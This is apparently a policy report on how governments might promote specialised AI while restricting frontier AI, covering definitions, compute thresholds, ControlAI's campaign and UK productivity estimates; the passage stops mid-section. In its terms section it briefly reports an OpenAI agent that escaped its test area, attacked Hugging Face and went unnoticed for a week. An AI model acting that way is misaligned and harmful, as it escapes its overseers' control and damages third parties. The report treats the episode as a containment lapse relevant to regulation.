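# Balancing the benefits of specialised AI against the risks of frontier AI in government policy

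## The policy choice and where it comes from

Governments want the growth, better public services and military strength that AI may bring, but they also want to avoid a catastrophe from the most capable systems. These aims partly conflict. One proposal, now common in British politics and also present in American politics, is to support AI built for a single job and restrict the most powerful general systems.

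A government might receive three bids for AI funding. The health ministry wants software that reads breast scans in every screening clinic, the industry ministry wants AI that spots faults on production lines, and the defence ministry wants drones that can navigate when an enemy jams the satellite signal. The government's own testing body then warns that the most capable models could advance beyond people's ability to control them. None of the three bids is for such a model, so it looks as if ministers can approve them all and also act on the warning. Most of the difficulty lies in finding out whether they can.

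The example is invented, but its parts are real. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced in August that its Center for AI in Manufacturing would join a national programme to speed up AI innovation. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI has the power to transform healthcare and drive growth. He also warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems build their own successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was relying on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI's directors believe capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but remain "highly uncertain". The directors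 also see no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

### The terms

Specialised AI, or narrow AI, is built for one task or field. The scan reader, for example, has learned from mammograms to mark suspicious tissue, but it cannot draft a letter to the patient. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, write letters, computer code and passable summaries of medical papers.

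Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents built on them. An agent is a program that lets a model act on a computer over many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic's Mythos is a frontier model that the company said was too dangerous to release for general use, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). A model stops being frontier AI when better ones appear, although it can still do everything it could before.

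Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and definitions differ in a way that matters for law. Some people define it by mental ability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised an open letter against superintelligence in October 2025, meant systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Others define it by power. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A bill now before the US House of Representatives uses both approaches. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers AI that either surpasses people across most fields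 or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the second criterion, a very dangerous specialised system might count as superintelligence, although most people don't use the word that way.

Since late September 2026, an executive order has directed US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and for now the new phrase covers the same technologies as the old one, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. A US document on "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about a specialised program that analyses X-rays.

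The remaining two terms describe dangers. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, national collapse or human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The two can overlap, but either can happen without the other. A terrorist who used an obedient model to make a pathogen would cause a catastrophe with no loss of control, and a system could escape its operators' control and do little damage. The second case is closer to what happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent left its test area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ahmed reports that the agent was outside for a week before OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face detected and contained it, so people regained control, and the episode is better described as a lapse in containment than as full loss of control.

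Whether a full loss of control over AI will ever happen is disputed. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to it as theoretical and its likelihood and impact as uncertain. It also notes that MI5, the domestic security service, included loss of control as a potential future threat in its October 2025 annual update.

### The ControlAI statement

The current British version of the proposal owes most to ControlAI, a UK non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet lawmakers one at a time and ask each of them to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which is three short paragraphs long. Signatories first note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then state that specialised AIs, such as those for science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public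 services", whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they call on the UK to introduce the binding regulation on "the most powerful AI systems" that the Labour Party promised in its election manifesto.

Signatories of this text praise specialised AI, condemn superintelligence, which does not exist, and ask for rules on a third group, the frontier models that companies are building now. The text does not mention ordinary general-purpose models, which offices use for much of their AI work today. A lawmaker can therefore sign without taking a view on them, which probably helps the campaign but leaves whoever drafts the policy to decide how to treat them.

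A signature also commits a lawmaker to less than ControlAI wants. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the extinction threat. He adds that he does not oppose AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness.

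ControlAI's accounts date the first briefings to September or November 2024. The most detailed count, by lgonza and a co-author, starts from zero contacts in December 2024. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter on 11 November 2025, less than a week after its 85th. The number passed 100 in December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 supporters, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ahmed gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July, and ControlAI's website had the same number in August, so either recruitment slowed after May or ControlAI stopped updating the figure.

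lgonza and a co-author put the figure of 125 in context by comparing ControlAI's campaign with eight others. They found it among the fastest, gaining about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three full-time advisers. Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size, gained about 45 a year. Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, so their choice of comparators deserves some suspicion. ControlAI compares less well with another campaign in their table, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which was behind the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Big Ask collected signatures from 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, while ControlAI had around 46 of 650, or 7%, in May.

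Some supporters know the subject from government, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. The supporters' signatures show that a fair number of lawmakers will say in public that AI could cause extinction, which very few would have done in 2023. The signatures are not evidence about whether specialised AI can deliver the growth that the statement attributes to it.

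Not all supporters want the same thing. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers went further than the statement and asked Burnham to back the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports the government's reply that the bill was not the right approach.

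### Four positions

Officials will encounter four answers to this choice. ControlAI's is to promote specialised AI and stop frontier AI before it reaches superintelligence. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* proposes a bill that would do this by outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence, making AISI the regulator, and letting "specialised and tool-like AI" thrive. People who would advance both kinds reply that the largest benefits, including military ones, come from frontier AI, so a country that stops developing it would lose them. The Trump administration is closest to this view, with its stated priority of winning the AI race against China. Others think that talk of catastrophe is overblown and may even feed the companies' hype, and they would regulate particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, rather than models. A fourth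 group doubts that specialised systems are the safer kind, because a biological design tool (a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material) might help someone make a pathogen. They would monitor such systems as closely as frontier AI.

### Who decides

In Britain, the prime minister, Burnham, will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee charged with unlocking AI's opportunities while managing it safely. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet. Ministers have not agreed on an approach, however. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling in October to settle how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers have spent far more time with industry than with campaigners. Across 350 meetings on AI at the science and technology department, lgonza and the co-author counted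 8.7 industry representatives for every one from outside industry.

Ministers can fund, test and persuade, but they usually need legislation to bind companies. Parliament has passed no law specifically for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills in Washington that would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none is law. For now, the White House acts through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The "advance both" position is less hands-off in practice than it sounds. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing, but Hashim and colleagues think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

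Defence ministries buy and build AI systems for their own aims. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November. The office's head described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Two testing institutes supply much of the technical evidence. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models and advises ministers, but has no regulatory powers. Burnham's announcement is consistent with this lack of powers, since he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

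Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and evaluates advanced models for safety and capability before release. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings. Officials in other countries now have less independent American evidence than a year ago, even though most frontier models are American.

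Regulators are better placed to oversee specialised AI than frontier AI. A medical regulator can check AI that reads medical scans, and an aviation regulator can license a civilian drone, using their existing powers. Britain has no regulator whose main job is overseeing frontier models, which has led to calls to create one.

### The steps, in order

The decision breaks down into steps, and their order matters because later steps use the answers to earlier ones. In practice, an official will go through the steps more than once.

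1. Decide which systems count as specialised and which as frontier, in terms that a court could apply.
2. Estimate what AI adds to the economy and to public services.
3. Estimate the military benefits, and decide which rules bind the armed forces.
4. Check how much of all this specialised AI can deliver alone. If the scan reader turns out to need a frontier model underneath, restricting the frontier costs more than it first seemed.
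5. Estimate the risk of catastrophe, and how far a given restriction would reduce it.
6. Weigh the benefits against the risk.
7. Allow for rival states and for developers abroad, whom a national law may not reach. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, a G20 agreement on AI, is one attempt to deal with them.
8. Choose what to support and what to restrict.
9. Give the work to a regulator, and decide whether the body that promotes AI should also be the one that controls its dangers.

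## Deciding which systems count as specialised and which as frontier

ControlAI's statement calls for binding regulation on "the most powerful AI systems". A court could not apply that phrase, because a company cannot tell whether its own model qualifies. A usable law needs a test that a developer can run before paying to train a model and that an inspector can check afterwards. Legislators have mostly used four criteria: the computing power used to train a model, the range of tasks it can do, the capabilities it shows in testing, and the size of its developer.

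UK officials have little to build on when deciding which systems count as specialised and which as frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the UK and the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. It identifies 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or of a sub-class such as generative AI. Just over two-thirds of these definitions leave out the ability to do many kinds of task. Only five of the twenty binding instruments define the class. The UK has six definitions, none of them in binding law.

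### The four legal tests

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that chips perform while training a model. Engineers can estimate it in advance. For most current designs, they multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

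| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP | The model can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | It is a general-purpose model | Presumption of "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Broad training data, general outputs, adaptable to many tasks | Frontier model |
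| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as California's | Frontier model |

The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest. The European threshold of 10²⁵ creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the Act is concerned with, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

Compute is a popular way to identify frontier systems because a regulator can count it before the model exists, though few people think compute itself makes a model dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

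If compute were the only test, a large enough weather model would count as frontier AI. The European and American laws avoid this by adding a test of breadth. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which protects specialised AI more than any other part of the law, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality and is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ...". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech or only models the weather falls outside this definition even if it exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

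The difficulty is counting tasks. Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations, find genes and write new DNA sequences. A biologist might count these as three tasks, while a lawyer might count them as one because the system's inputs and outputs are all DNA.

A capability test measures what the finished model can do. The AI Act uses its compute figure as a proxy for such a test: a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses capability alone and sets no fixed compute figure. It covers models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", so the best genome model in the world could well qualify. Under its definition, whether a model counts as frontier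 can also depend on the model's tools and permissions. That is realistic, since a model with access to a company's servers can do more harm than the same model without it.

Classifying systems by capability comes closest to addressing what governments fear, but it has practical drawbacks. Test results come after training, when a model the law was meant to prevent may already exist, and evaluators can miss an ability that users later find. Developers also can't be sure when they start whether the law will apply to their model.

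The developer's size mainly determines how heavy its regulatory burden should be. California gives extra duties to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's act, as amended in 2026, uses the same threshold. The threshold spares universities and start-ups the extra duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet would also be spared, however capable its model.

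### Definitions written to spare specialised AI

The laws above regulate frontier models. Two recent drafts would go further and ban superintelligence, so they also specify which systems they would not restrict.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Article VIII restricts research that would bring such a system closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. The article permits and encourages "application-specific" research, such as work on medical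 diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, provided that it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

The proviso is hard to apply because it depends on the effect of the research rather than its purpose. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from a 2017 paper whose main experiments were in machine translation. An official reviewing that paper under Article VIII would probably have classed it as application-specific. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. Their draft assigns such decisions to a "Research Controls division", which would also revise the categories as knowledge changes.

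The treaty's limits on training are blunter than its limits on research. Article IV bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the model is for. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. According to the draft's notes, sixteen high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hospital research group with that equipment could therefore train small models freely, but Evo 2 is over the upper limit. Article IV would prohibit a training run that Article VIII appears to encourage, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception, which it may do for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe. Specialised AI of that size would depend on an official's discretion, subject to a veto by Washington or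 Beijing.

The British draft defines the systems it covers by capability and contains no compute figure. ControlAI wrote it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Under clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligent system is one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft has no exemption for specialised AI, so a system that reads mammograms falls outside the definition only because it lacks these capabilities.

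Clause 3 on its own would cover no system that exists today, so most of the draft's practical effect comes from its clauses on "precursors". The draft lists four precursor skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it "independently", with people playing a nominal part or merely carrying out its directions. Deliberately and materially improving one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Frontier developers would have to change what they do, because their models get better at finding security flaws with almost every release.

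The precursor clauses can also apply to specialised systems. The draft bans work towards automated AI research, which it defines to include AI that designs AI chips without a person approving each main stage. A program that can only lay out chips might therefore be illegal if it worked without those approvals. Lawmakers who back the bill because it spares specialised AI may not have noticed this.

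Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, offers a simpler test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He looks at whether a system combines autonomy (acting without step-by-step direction), generality (covering many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He thinks people could lose control of a system that is strong in all three, while a system that is strong in only one or two can remain a tool. A self-driving car, for example, can remain a tool because it has a lot of autonomy but little generality.

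Unlike a compute figure, this test gives a reason for treating specialised AI differently. But the three properties have no agreed units, and a company can add autonomy after release by connecting a chatbot to tools and letting it run on its own. The model would then change category without any new training.

### Five systems under every test

Suppose an official has to classify five systems. A large medical-device company makes a mammogram reader. A technology giant makes a model that predicts protein structures. A non-profit makes a genome model the size of Evo 2. A start-up makes guidance software for military drones. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes this kind of software in Ukraine, where the models have millions of parameters and are about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Finally, a health service adapts a frontier chatbot, with a little extra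 training, to answer patients' questions. The compute figures below are assumptions, except for the genome model's.

| Test | Mammogram reader | Protein-structure model | Genome model | Drone guidance | Adapted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁴ | Under 10²⁰ | Over 10²⁶ |
| EU: general-purpose model | No | No | Probably not | Outside the Act | Yes |
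| EU: systemic risk | No | No | No | Outside the Act | Yes |
| California and New York: frontier model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer's revenue over $500m, taken alone | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| World Internet Conference: frontier AI | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely | Yes |
| MIRI treaty: training limits | Free | Needs approval | Banned without an exception | Free | Existing model may run, new one banned |
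| UK bill: precursor skills | None | None | Probably none | None | Probably some |
| Aguirre: properties in strength | One | One | One | One | Two, or three as an agent |

The revenue row looks the oddest because the mammogram reader meets the test and the genome model does not. This happens because revenue is a fact about the company rather than the product. California and New York avoid the problem by applying a revenue test only to models that have already met the compute and breadth tests.

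The tests give the most conflicting results for the genome model. It exceeds the EU's lower compute threshold, but the guidelines probably exclude it because it produces DNA rather than language or images. Its compute is a fiftieth of California's threshold. The MIRI treaty would ban its training, and the World Internet Conference's definition might include it. Whether the British bill covers it depends largely on how "independently" is interpreted, because a scientist normally chooses what the model should design and then has to make the design in a laboratory.

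Whether a system counts as specialised or frontier depends on which danger the rule is meant to address, so officials can't decide by studying the model more closely. If the concern is loss of control, a program that only completes DNA sequences belongs with specialised AI, because it has no obvious way to resist its operators. If the concern is that someone will make a pathogen, the same program may need a rule of its own, depending on how much such tools would help, which is disputed.

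The drone is specialised on every measure and is built to destroy things. The AI Act doesn't apply to it, because the Act excludes systems made exclusively for military use. Specialised systems are therefore not necessarily harmless, although the campaign literature sometimes reads as if they were.

The chatbot is the most important case for a health ministry. Patients use it to discuss appointments and medicines, and the ministry may well list it as a specialised product, but it runs on a model that can also write computer code. The Commission's guidelines sensibly treat a body that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as its legal provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. The health service would stay below that level, and the original developer would keep its obligations. The MIRI treaty is unexpectedly permissive about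 existing models, since it lets people keep running models from before the treaty and adapt them within a limit of 10²³ FLOP, but the next version of the chatbot would be illegal.

### The objection to compute thresholds

In January 2026, Gupta and Reddie argued that American policy is based on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it.

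Gupta and Reddie first object that task-specific weapons fall below compute thresholds. The Ukrainian drone models run on small onboard computers, each roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No compute threshold in current law would cover either case.

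Critics also complain that thresholds don't last, because they stand in for a harm that nobody has defined. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that used amounts of computing to control exports of chips and models. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that this happened because officials had never said what weapons use they were trying to prevent, and so had no evidence to offer when the argument moved to competitiveness.

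History supports them more on export controls than on training thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The order is no longer in force, but California and New York have since written that threshold into statute. A clear definition of harm might not have saved the export framework, though, since a new administration can drop any rule it dislikes.

Their own proposal would not separate the systems this policy needs to promote from those it needs to restrict. They define AI weaponisation as the deliberate use, or "objective immediate capability", of a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create "an asymmetric advantage in conflict". Almost everything a defence ministry buys is meant to create an advantage in conflict. The definition would be useful for deciding which exports to control, but it would restrict much of the specialised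 AI that governments want to promote.

Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions, start from nearly the opposite assumption. They treat loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as dangers of advanced general-purpose systems, not narrow ones. If they are right, a law meant to prevent catastrophe can leave out specialised AI, and the drones are a matter for arms control.

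However, the study used this rule to decide which legal documents to include and did not test it. It also excluded every instrument on defence and national security, so its results do not apply to complaints about weapons. The rule is also stronger for loss of control than for biological weapons. Losing control of a system seems to require one that can plan and act in many settings, which a drone's guidance software cannot do. Helping somebody make a biological weapon requires only the right biological knowledge, which a specialised model might have.

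Gupta and Reddie seem right that compute thresholds are a bad filter for weapons, but wrong to suppose that this rules them out for other purposes. A threshold combined with a breadth test is a fair first filter for loss of control. A government worried about dangerous specialised systems should define them separately, by the harm they make possible. Few governments have done so. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, which usually means that the authorities act after the harm.

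### How the line goes wrong

An efficient model can fall below a compute threshold and still perform as well as models above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Gupta and Reddie call state of the art, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twenty-fifth of California's threshold. A threshold has failed in this way when a model matches the regulated ones in independent tests but appears on no regulator's list. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing each time it runs, which a count of training operations omits. The obvious remedy is the EU's power to designate models below the threshold, but it works only if somebody tests models that no law yet covers.

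The reverse problem arises when a general model is sold as a specialised product, like the health chatbot. A regulator can check for this by asking the supplier which model the product runs on, then removing the product's instructions and giving it unrelated work. The chatbot could probably write a poem and fix a computer program, which the mammogram reader could not do. Without this check, a company could put its newest frontier model inside a "legal assistant" or a "tutor" and claim the exemption for specialised AI. Ministers could also mistake such products for specialised systems when they count the benefits of specialised AI.

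Compute thresholds also go out of date in two ways. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held from mid-2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then would need about a ninth as much two years later, or roughly 10²⁴. An unchanged threshold would therefore let through much more capable models than it did in 2024. Cheaper chips also push ordinary models over the threshold, so a regulator may find its register filling with systems that nobody regards as frontier.

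The usual answer is to revise thresholds regularly, but each revision gives companies another chance to lobby for a looser rule, as Gupta and Reddie warn. The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but legislators make the decision. The MIRI treaty would let its director-general tighten a threshold immediately where delay is a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This is the fastest of the three procedures, and it suits a technology that can improve sharply between legislative sessions. A national version would need the regulator to publish the test results behind each change, so that a company asking for a higher threshold would have to dispute the evidence and not just the cost.

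## Estimating what AI adds to the economy and public services

Most of these legal distinctions separate the mammogram reader from the patients' chatbot, so a government that wants to promote one and restrict the other needs to know what each is worth. Published estimates rarely show this. They usually give a single figure for AI as a whole, in percentage points of yearly productivity growth, and an official has to break it down to see what it includes.

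### From one task to a national figure

Many estimates follow the method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). As long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, its effect on the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks it affects multiplied by the average saving on each. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth economics. If a task accounts for 2% of the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, total output can rise by about 0.2%.

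Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treat adoption separately from the saving per task, because a tool saves nothing unless people use it. Their paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), takes the saving per task from experiments on workers. The experiments found gains of about 14% in customer service and up to 56% in coding, and the paper uses 30%, the average of the three most precise results.

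They estimate the share of tasks affected using a catalogue of American occupations in which other researchers had judged whether a language model could make each task much faster. Economists call the tasks that it could speed up this much "exposed". In finance, IT and professional services, between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

Adoption means the share of firms that use AI in their core business, which excludes firms that only use it occasionally, such as to draft an email. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Their slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones.

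Suppose that 40% of a country's tasks are exposed to AI and that adoption rises from 5% to 30% of firms in ten years. AI use then spreads to a further 10% of the economy (40% × 25%). With a 30% saving on those tasks, total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and equipment, rises by 3% over the decade, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. Output per hour worked rises faster, because firms also invest in more equipment. In the OECD's earlier *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points in total factor productivity corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity. The country in this example would therefore gain a little under half a point a year in output per hour.

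### Why Acemoglu and the OECD disagree

Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across the G7. They expect the largest gains in Britain and the United States, at 0.4 to 1.3 points, because finance and professional services make up a large part of those economies. They put Acemoglu's estimate for the United States at 0.1 points.

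The gap is easier to explain in terms of total factor productivity. Acemoglu estimates that about a fifth of tasks are exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI in only 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. He expects AI to cut the total cost of these tasks by about 14%, so the productivity gain is roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), by OECD researchers, estimates a gain of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year for the United States.

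Dividing the OECD range by its 30% saving implies that AI would have to reach roughly 10% of the economy at the low end and 23% at the high end, two to five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The OECD team's saving per task is only about twice his, mainly because he counts savings on labour alone, while they assume that faster work also saves computers and office space. At the low end, these two differences contribute about equally to the gap between the estimates. At the high end, most of the gap comes from how many firms use AI and for how much of their work.

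Both assumptions about reach are weak. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to the cost of using a language model in an office. The OECD assumes that firms adopting AI use it for every exposed task, which few do. The OECD's slow scenario seems the safer figure for planning, since the faster ones depend on both rapid adoption and new software that exposes more tasks to AI.

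Both methods also leave out gains that could be much larger. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu dismisses faster research in a single sentence, although more computing-intensive research could double the rate of productivity growth. This is a fair criticism of his paper's scope, but the doubling is only a possibility, and nobody has measured such an effect across an economy. The OECD's exposure scores also describe the language models of 2023 and software built around them, so they miss three years of progress at the frontier. These omissions make the estimates more useful for valuing AI that companies already sell than for estimating what a restriction on future models would cost.

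### The British figures

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (18 November 2026), puts a monetary value on the OECD's range for Britain. It estimates that an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of growth would add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, based on current GDP.

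The £38 billion is 1.3% of about £2.92 trillion. Growth of 1.3% a year compounds to 13.8% over ten years, or £403 billion on the same base. The committee gives no money figure for the bottom of the range, but by the same method, growth of 0.4% a year is worth about £12 billion in the first year and compounds to 4.1%, or about £120 billion, after ten. The committee's full range would therefore be £12–38 billion in the first year and £120–400 billion after ten years.

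The phrase "each year" can also mislead. The £38 billion is the amount by which yearly output rises in one year, and the next year's rise comes on top of it. The £400 billion is the difference in a single year's output at the end of the decade. BCG's *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* also gives a figure of £400 billion, but that is the sum of all the gains over ten years in its lowest scenario. Summed the same way, the committee's high case would exceed £2 trillion.

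| Estimate for the UK | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Money figure | What the money figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, low end (same method) | 0.4 | £12bn, then £120bn | Higher yearly output after one year and after ten |
| Committee, high end | 1.3 | £38bn, then £400bn | Higher yearly output after one year and after ten |
| UK government | 0.39–1.27 | £55–140bn | Higher yearly output in 2030 |
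| BCG | 0.3–0.8 | £400bn–£1tn | Total of all gains over ten years |

The government's row comes from *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT starts from the same OECD study but allows for gradual adoption. In its medium scenario, the share of firms using AI grows from 5% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2030 and 47% in 2034. The 2030 share is 40.8% of the 2034 share, so DSIT assumes that 40.8% of the ten-year gain of 10.1% will have arrived by 2030. That is 4.1% of a £2,840 billion economy, or £117 billion.

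DSIT's formula overstates the gain because it includes firms that had already adopted AI in 2024. These firms can't contribute to growth after 2024, yet the formula attributes about a tenth of the decade's gain to them before the decade starts. If only new adoption counts, 34% of the medium scenario's gain arrives by 2030, worth about £97 billion, and the range falls from £55–140 billion to roughly £44–120 billion. DSIT does call its estimate "highly uncertain".

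Ministers tend to quote the top of such ranges. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* (June 2026) gives the OECD's full range in percentage points but only the upper figure in pounds, "up to £140 billion", which it dates to 2035, five years later than DSIT does. Livermore (2025), a Treasury minister, quoted an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points a year, with no lower figure, in *Business*, a written answer to Parliament. Baroness Lloyd (2026), however, gave the whole range of £55–140 billion in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*.

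### What trials have measured

Trials test one product in one setting, which makes them a useful check on national figures. The best evidence for a specialised medical tool comes from Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones.

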